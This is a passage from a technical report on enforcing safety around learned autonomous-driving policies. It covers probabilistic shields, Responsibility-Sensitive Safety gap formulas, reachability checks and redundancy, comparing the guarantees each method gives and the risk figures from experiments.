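If the policy makes no commitment, the shield has to assume what it would have done in the situations that didn't occur. Heck and colleagues define two extremes. Their optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible in those situations. It adds up the extra risk along the path the car actually took, weighted by the probability of that path, and intervenes once the sum exceeds the extra risk the limit allows. It never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but it can allow policies that exceed it. Around the bend, overtaking a truck adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is just acceptable. Overtaking a tractor also adds 0.5, so the shield allows the policy that always crashes.

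The pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour everywhere else. It guarantees that the limit holds but blocks overtaking in both cases. In the experiments by Heck and colleagues, it was as restrictive as a shield that allows no avoidable risk.

A saturated shield lies between these extremes. It stays within the limit, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. For the bend, one saturated shield permits overtaking trucks and another permits overtaking tractors. Heck and colleagues choose between them using logs of what a policy tried to do. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through the logs one choice at a time. They calculate the worst failure probability that the shield would permit with that choice added, and add it only if this probability stays within the limit. The order matters, because allowing a useless risk early can prevent the shield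 from allowing a useful one later.

The shield can also come to allow more choices during use, but only between runs. It blocks a new choice the first time, checks it after the run, and may allow it in the next one. Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield in the middle of a run could let an unsafe policy through, even if every version of the shield is safe by itself.

One study compared these shields on four small problems, two of them about drone delivery. In a power-management task, a variant of the δ-shield let a reward-seeking policy fail 47.9% of the time when the limit was 1%. The study's own shield, built from a log, kept the failure rate at 1.0%.

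A risk allowance gives a policy less extra freedom when the limit is stricter. In one drone task with a 20% limit, the shield built from a log allowed 66% of the reward-seeking policy's choices, compared with 21% for a shield that allows no avoidable risk. With a 1% limit, it allowed 22%. A more cautious policy gained much more at 1%, where the log-based shield allowed 83% of its choices and the stricter shield allowed 55%. At the far lower limits that cars require, a shield with a risk allowance may not permit much more than one without.

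### Learning the model from data

All of these guarantees apply to the model, and nobody knows the true transition probabilities of traffic. One remedy is to estimate a range for each probability and design the shield for the worst values in that range. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds such a shield from recorded data and proves that, with a chosen confidence, the allowed actions are safe enough in the true MDP. This supplies the δ missing from the left-turn guarantee. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine worst-case probabilities with similar confidence guarantees. They prove that their shield admits exactly the policies that are safe under the worst case.

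These methods need a lot of data when the limit is low. By the rule of three, showing from observation alone that an action in a given state leads to a collision at most once in 10,000 times takes about 30,000 collision-free observations. The left-turn problem with one other car has about 162,000 states and four actions, so treating every combination separately would take some 19 billion observations. Assuming that pedestrians behave alike in similar states greatly reduces this number, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

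*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) replaces the full model with rules written as a short logic program. One rule might be that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Neural networks supply the probability that there is an obstacle, so the shield can take uncertain sensors into account. The shield then multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

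This reduces risk but sets no upper limit on it. Suppose an obstacle is ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating into it causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If the policy is equally likely to accelerate or brake, and braking is certain to be safe, the shield lowers the chance of accelerating from 50% to 22%. The crash probability falls from 36% to 16%, which is still far too high.

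In three simulated games, Yang and colleagues' shield led to about half as many safety violations as unshielded RL. But a shield with an inadequate model can make driving worse. They also tested a conventional shield, which rejects any action its sensors mark as unsafe. In a car-racing game, it caused 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors, because the sensors did not capture the car's inertia.

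Looking further ahead would help with inertia, but the cost rises steeply. In Pac-Man, evaluating the logic program took 0.01 seconds when it looked one step ahead and 27 seconds when it looked four steps ahead. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid this by judging whole manoeuvres, called options, such as driving to the next junction. A neural network learns from experience how likely each option is to finish safely:

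P(safe | s, o) = E[ ∏ P(safe | sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the product runs over the steps of option o, and the logic rules give the safety of each step. On a map where the car sometimes repeated its last movement against its will, this shield caused 98% fewer violations than the step-by-step version if the network had trained beforehand, and 75% fewer if it learned along the way. These are counts from experiments, though, and the method doesn't bound the probability of a violation. Ascari and colleagues also assume that the rules are correct and the sensors free of noise.

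A shield can also learn to predict the surroundings from camera images. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, train a world model and use it to simulate many short futures before each action. If too many of these futures contain a violation, a backup policy takes over. The guarantee assumes that the world model is accurate and that the backup policy, which is also learned, has already learned to be safe. Even then, showing a risk of at most 10⁻⁴ requires about 30,000 simulated futures without a violation per decision, or 300,000 a second for a car that decides ten times a second.

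### How large a problem each shield has handled

| Shield | What it needs | Largest test | Limit on total failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouton and colleagues | Full traffic model, known routes | One left turn, about 162,000 states in the larger calculation | Only up to T(1−λ), for one other road user |
| Jansen and colleagues | Model of how others move, learned from observation | Pac-Man, about 10¹² states, ten steps ahead | None |
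| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, 2025 | All probabilities that affect safety | Pac-Man with one ghost, over 100,000 states | Yes, in the model |
| Heck and colleagues, built from logs | Full model and a log of choices | Drone delivery, 87,000 states | Yes, in the model |
| Yang and colleagues | Safety rules and sensor probabilities | Car-racing game | None |
| Ascari and colleagues | Correct rules, perfect sensors, ready-made options | City map of 43 × 43 squares | None |
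| Goodall and Belardinelli | Accurate world model, safe backup policy | Simulated robots with camera images | Only over a short look-ahead |

The number of states is a much bigger obstacle than the speed of the finished shield, because the number multiplies with every road user. Adding a second car and a second pedestrian to the left-turn grid would increase it from 23 million states to 2.7 trillion. The finished shields that Heck and colleagues tested could check at least 700 choices a second on one processor core, far more than the ten a car needs.

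Jansen and colleagues handled their 10¹² states by splitting the calculation into many pieces of about a million states each, and the largest game took about six hours. This worked because they looked only ten steps ahead, so distant ghosts didn't matter, and because they calculated the risk from each ghost separately. A car's shield could also treat road users separately, as Bouton and colleagues did. But with twelve road users and a risk of 10⁻⁴ from each, the total risk could reach 1.2 × 10⁻³ per turn, even if the manoeuvres needed to avoid them never conflicted.

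## Fixed safety rules and backup controllers around a learned policy

A shield with a probability threshold depends on how likely other road users are to take each action, and nobody knows those probabilities well. Engineers can instead set limits on what other road users might do, such as the hardest they might brake, and prove that the car avoids a collision as long as everyone stays within them. Hand-written rules or a backup controller then enforce safety, and the learned policy handles comfort and progress. The remaining probability of failure is the probability that someone exceeds the limits or that the car misjudges the situation.

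### Learned goals and a fixed planner

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that no crash penalty could make a learned policy safe, so in 2016 they proposed splitting the policy into two parts. A learned function turns the situation into a set of "Desires", and a fixed planner turns the Desires into a path for the next second.

One example is a double merge, where two streams of traffic join and some cars in each stream have to cross to the other side. The Desires are a target speed, a position across the road in half-lane steps, and a label for every other vehicle that sets whether the car should give way to it, go first or keep clear of its path. The planner gives each possible path a cost. If the label is "give way", for example, the cost rises unless the car reaches the crossing point at least half a second after the other vehicle. The planner then picks the lowest-cost path that stays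 on the road and doesn't come close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time. Because these last two conditions are hard constraints, the planner won't produce a path into a gap that doesn't exist, even if the network's Desires direct the car there.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained the network by imitation and then by self-play. They call the result a demonstration because it relied on proprietary software and data, and they give no crash rate. The constraints depend on predictions, so the car can still hit a vehicle that is not where the planner predicted. The path also covers only one second, while a car at 20 m/s needs 2.5 seconds to stop even if it brakes at 8 m/s². A collision-free path can therefore end where no manoeuvre can prevent a crash.

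### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A year later the same researchers replaced the predictions with worst-case limits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical version of the legal duty of care. Under RSS, a car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where its view is limited and avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

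The simplest rule concerns following distance. In the worst case, the car ahead suddenly brakes at its maximum, a_max. The car behind is accelerating at a_acc when this happens, goes on doing so for its response time ρ, and then brakes at no less than a_min. If the rear car travels at vᵣ and the front car at v_f, the smallest safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½a_acc ρ² + (vᵣ + a_acc ρ)² / (2a_min) − v_f² / (2a_max),

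or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (45 mph). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.4 metres before braking and 57.8 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is about 43 metres. This is slightly more than the two-second gap that driving instructors recommend.

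The proof is an induction over time. In RSS, a situation is dangerous once the gap falls below d, and from then on the car must respond as the formula assumes. No collision can happen before that moment, when the gap is still just large enough for the car to stop. The car therefore either stops without a collision or gets back to a safe gap, and the argument applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked version of this proof, made with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The paper also translates the proved model into Python code so that testers can measure where a simulator departs from the model.

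RSS calculates a separate limit on the car's acceleration for each other vehicle and applies the strictest. Adding a road user therefore adds one calculation, whereas it multiplies the number of states in a probabilistic shield. The limits never conflict, because braking harder satisfies all of them. This works only because the rule for following another vehicle never requires a car to speed up, for instance to get away from a vehicle approaching fast from behind.

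The proof does not rule out every collision, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars beside it swerve into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident. If all road users followed RSS and its assumptions held, there would be no accidents.

### How hard will the car ahead brake?

Suppose the car ahead in the example has better tyres than expected and brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. The rear car has kept its 43-metre gap and responds as RSS requires, but it still hits the other car at about 6 m/s (14 mph). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails in this case. A cautious designer could assume harder braking, but allowing for an instant stop would increase the gap to 68 metres. Leaving such gaps in dense traffic will annoy other drivers, who will probably keep moving into them. Shalev-Shwartz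 and colleagues want regulators to choose reasonable values. That would settle what a car may assume, but other drivers could still act outside those assumptions.

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, an Intel-funded study, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined how much the values vary and calculated safe gaps from 1.4 to 727 metres for two cars travelling at 25 m/s. Most of this range comes from differences in the following car's grip and brakes. The table shows their results when the car ahead can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²).

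| Braking the following car can count on | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| 0.05 g (ice) | 695 m |
| 0.1 g | 338 m |
| 0.3 g | 100 m |
| 0.6 g | 41 m |
| 1 g | 17 m |

A car's braking performance is uncertain because brakes overheat, tyres wear and puddles wet the brake discs. Other events violate the safety rules' assumptions outright. The car ahead may hit a fallen boulder or swerve to reveal a much slower vehicle, or a truck may spill its load across the road.

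Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula misses some collisions, because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. In the calculation, a rear car with better brakes could pass through the front car and still stop behind it. If the rear car in the first example brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4, the formula gives a safe gap of zero. The cars need 2.4 metres, because the front car slows down first. The original proof assumes that the front car has the stronger brakes, so it remains valid but doesn't apply here. Koopman and colleagues supply a formula that covers both cases.

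One proposal for avoiding overly cautious driving is to divide the car's operating domain into small parts, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, and prove a safe gap for the worst case within each. The car could then follow at 41 metres on a dry day instead of 695. It would have to recognise which part it is in, and it could use indirect evidence, for example by slowing down before a bridge in near-freezing weather. This is a sensible way to organise the problem, but the uncertainty now lies in whether the car identifies the conditions correctly. If it mistakes an icy road for a dry one, it keeps a seventeenth of the gap it needs, and the proof does not limit how often that happens.

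### Checking every reachable state

RSS works in situations for which someone has derived a formula. Set-based reachability covers other situations by calculating every position that other road users could reach within the assumed limits. The car may take an action only if it can then stay clear of all those positions.

The car ahead in the earlier example travels at 20 m/s and may brake at up to 8 m/s² but won't accelerate. After one second it will have moved 16 to 20 metres, and after two seconds 24 to 40 metres. Because this range widens so quickly, the software can't plan far ahead without running out of free road. It therefore plans only a short way ahead and checks that its own car could end up somewhere it can remain safely, such as stopped at the roadside.

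*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes how to combine such checks with a learned policy. An action passes the check if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one action that passes. A car that starts in a safe state therefore always has a safe action left. The check may reject some safe actions, but it never accepts an unsafe one if its model includes everything the real car and traffic can do.

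The software can enforce the check in three ways. Replacement swaps a rejected action for another one, either a random action that passes or a fixed emergency manoeuvre. Projection finds the closest action that passes:

minimise ‖a − â‖ subject to â passing the check,

where a is the proposed action and â the one the car carries out. If full acceleration fails, for example, the car accelerates as hard as the check permits. Masking removes the failing actions before the network chooses, as in the left-turn shield of Bouton and colleagues, so the software has to know which actions are safe at every step.

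Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated drone, using five RL algorithms with ten random seeds each. All three prevented every safety violation, while unprotected RL still had some after training. On the drone, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least. Projection tended to leave the drone at the edge of the safe region, where the range of safe next actions was narrow, and small numerical errors could make its optimisation problem unsolvable. Adding a small penalty for every intervention raised the reward of replacement and projection above that of unprotected RL, so safety need not reduce performance, at least in simple tasks.

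Keeping a lone drone hovering in mild disturbances is much easier than driving a car through a junction with pedestrians. Krasowski and colleagues surveyed 47 studies of provably safe RL and found few real-world applications, partly because of computing time. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can handle regions of almost any shape, but it becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables. Set-based methods can handle more variables, but only with simpler shapes that overestimate what other road users can do, so a car that relies on them may stop for dangers that could never arise.

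### Certifying each command with a stated chance of violation

Worst-case methods also need a firm limit on every disturbance, but sensor noise or a gust of wind may not have one. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) instead allows a stated chance of violating the safety constraints.

Each time the learned policy proposes a command, an optimiser looks for a short plan that begins with this command, stays within all the limits and ends in a state from which the car can stay safe. If such a plan exists, the car carries out the command. Otherwise it uses the closest command for which there is a plan. The rest of the previous plan remains as a backup, so once the optimiser has found a first plan, the car always has one to follow.

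A real car drifts away from its plan, both because the model is imperfect and because of random disturbances. The designer therefore calculates a "tube" around the plan that contains the car with probability at least p at each step, and tightens the limits by the width of the tube. If 𝒳 is the set of permitted states and xₖ the car's state at step k, the theorem states that

Pr(xₖ ∈ 𝒳) ≥ p for every step k,

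whatever the learned policy proposes.

In the test, a simulated car learned to follow a winding path without moving more than 1 metre from the centre of a narrow road. Wabersich and colleagues set p at 98% and built the model from 30 seconds of driving data. The tube reduced the permitted distance from 1 metre to 0.87 metres. Over the first 30 attempts, the unprotected car left the road many times and the protected one never did. Protection made learning slightly slower and the final driving slightly worse.

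The result is much better than the theorem guarantees. The theorem allows a 2% chance of violation at each step, and each attempt had 60 steps. Those chances add up to 120%, so the theorem doesn't limit the chance that the car leaves the road at some point during an attempt.

To match the human rate of fatal crashes, a designer would have to raise p until the failure probability was about 7 × 10⁻¹² per decision. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, a tube for that level is only about twice as wide as one for 98%. If the designer knows only their variance, it is about 50,000 times as wide, which would leave the car no room to drive. The guarantee therefore depends on the shape of the distribution's far tails, where there is almost no data. The overall p also can't exceed the probability that the model is right, and 30 seconds of driving can't justify near-certainty about that.

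### Perception errors and redundancy

All these methods rely on measured positions and speeds. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, it can't check its distance to them, and the safety proof applies only to a scene without that pedestrian. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that the perception system must also be verified to be accurate within known error limits.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundancy, with at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object. They say that about 10⁵ hours of recorded driving can then show that the system meets a target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, instead of the 10⁹ hours that direct testing would take. Less driving is needed because the error probabilities of independent subsystems multiply. If each subsystem makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 30,000, and the errors are independent, both make one in the same hour about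 once in 10⁹ hours. By the rule of three, it takes roughly 100,000 hours without a dangerous error to show that one subsystem is this reliable.

The same reasoning supports putting a checker next to a learned planner. Salako and Muhammad describe an architecture in which a main channel proposes the car's movements and a separate channel checks them. A selector then accepts the proposal, rejects it or switches to a fallback that brings the car to a low-risk state. If each channel fails at 10⁻⁴ per hour and the failures are independent, the channels fail together at about 10⁻⁸ per hour.

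But suppose 1% of the failures affect both channels at once. Shared failures then occur at 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the system is 100 times less reliable than calculated. Channels can share a camera, a map or a set of training data. Even very different designs may struggle with the same pedestrian in heavy rain.

If a channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, at most one in 10,000 of its failures can be shared if shared failures are to stay at or below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 observed failures, none of them shared. A channel would need 300 million hours to produce that many failures, the same time it would take to test the complete system. Butler and Finelli's objection to voting programs in aircraft also applies here. Redundancy surely makes a car safer, but the reliability of the separate parts is not enough to demonstrate the full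 benefit.

A checker can also intervene when there is no danger, and unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. Salako and Muhammad explain why such false alarms are hard to count. Later recordings usually show whether the checker was right to let a plan through, but if it brakes, they can't show what would have happened otherwise. A safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Testers must simulate the missing events, so the estimated false-alarm rate depends on the simulator.

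Waymo and Nvidia already use this kind of design, and Waymo's low injury rate is good evidence that the combination works. But a safety layer can only enforce the rules that engineers have given it. The school-bus violations of 2025 exposed this limit, because a system that avoids hitting people doesn't stop a car from illegally passing a school bus.

### The 2025 intersection study

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, calculated how much each kind of error adds to the risk of an accident. The car in their model moves at random among eight conditions, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is driving faster than 15 m/s, and whether it is braking for a hazard. The rates at which it moves between conditions come from recordings of human drivers. In the model, accidents happen only during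 a hazard, and they are serious above 15 m/s and minor below.

The "driving policy" in this model includes both the planner and its safety monitor, so its failure rate counts only failures the monitor doesn't prevent. Popov and colleagues first assumed a perception system that initially misses one hazard in 1,000 and a policy that never fails after timely detection. The probability of an accident over 9,100 hours, about a year of nonstop driving, was about 0.2%. They then assumed perfect perception and a policy that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour during hazards, and the probability was just over 3%. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, it was well below 1%.

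Policy failures at the higher rate therefore led to 12 times as many serious accidents as perception failures did, and about 17 times as many minor ones. When both could fail, the policy's failure rate almost entirely determined the result. Varying the probability of overlooking a hazard between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ made hardly any difference, because an overlooked hazard led to an accident only if the system also failed to recover in time.

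Perception may still matter a great deal on real roads. The calculations assume that the car always detects an overlooked hazard eventually, after 0.8 to 2.9 seconds on average, and that no accident can happen before it does. They leave out pedestrians whom the car never detects. The study better supports the conclusion that a planner and its monitor must together be extremely reliable even when perception works perfectly.

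Popov and colleagues consider the resulting safety modest and worse than that of human drivers. Their own figures don't clearly support that comparison. At the 60 km/h they assume, the 1.2% probability of a serious accident means about one per 45 million km, while they estimate that human drivers go several million km between injuries. The car does worse than people only if a substantial share of its serious accidents are fatal. But the model leaves out accidents that even a perfect car couldn't avoid, so a real car would have more accidents than it predicts.

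### Blame and harm

RSS guarantees that a car doesn't cause accidents, not that few people get hurt. Reachability methods often make the same distinction. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers commonly weaken their goal to "legal safety", which excludes violations that other road users make inevitable. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) defends this choice by arguing that a car can't avoid every situation in which someone else could hit it, and would block traffic if it tried.

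That is a fair reason to leave some crashes out of a proof, but those crashes still injure people. In most of the Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Under the rule on following distance, the driver behind would usually be responsible. A robotaxi that braked earlier and more gently might prevent some of these crashes, but this wouldn't improve its record under a guarantee based on blame.

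RSS requires a car to avoid accidents when it can do so safely, and this may save many lives, as Waymo's simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler suggests. The EU's figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour covers both the crashes a car causes and those it fails to avoid. A company that has proved its car will never cause an accident would therefore still have to measure how often people die in crashes the car doesn't cause.
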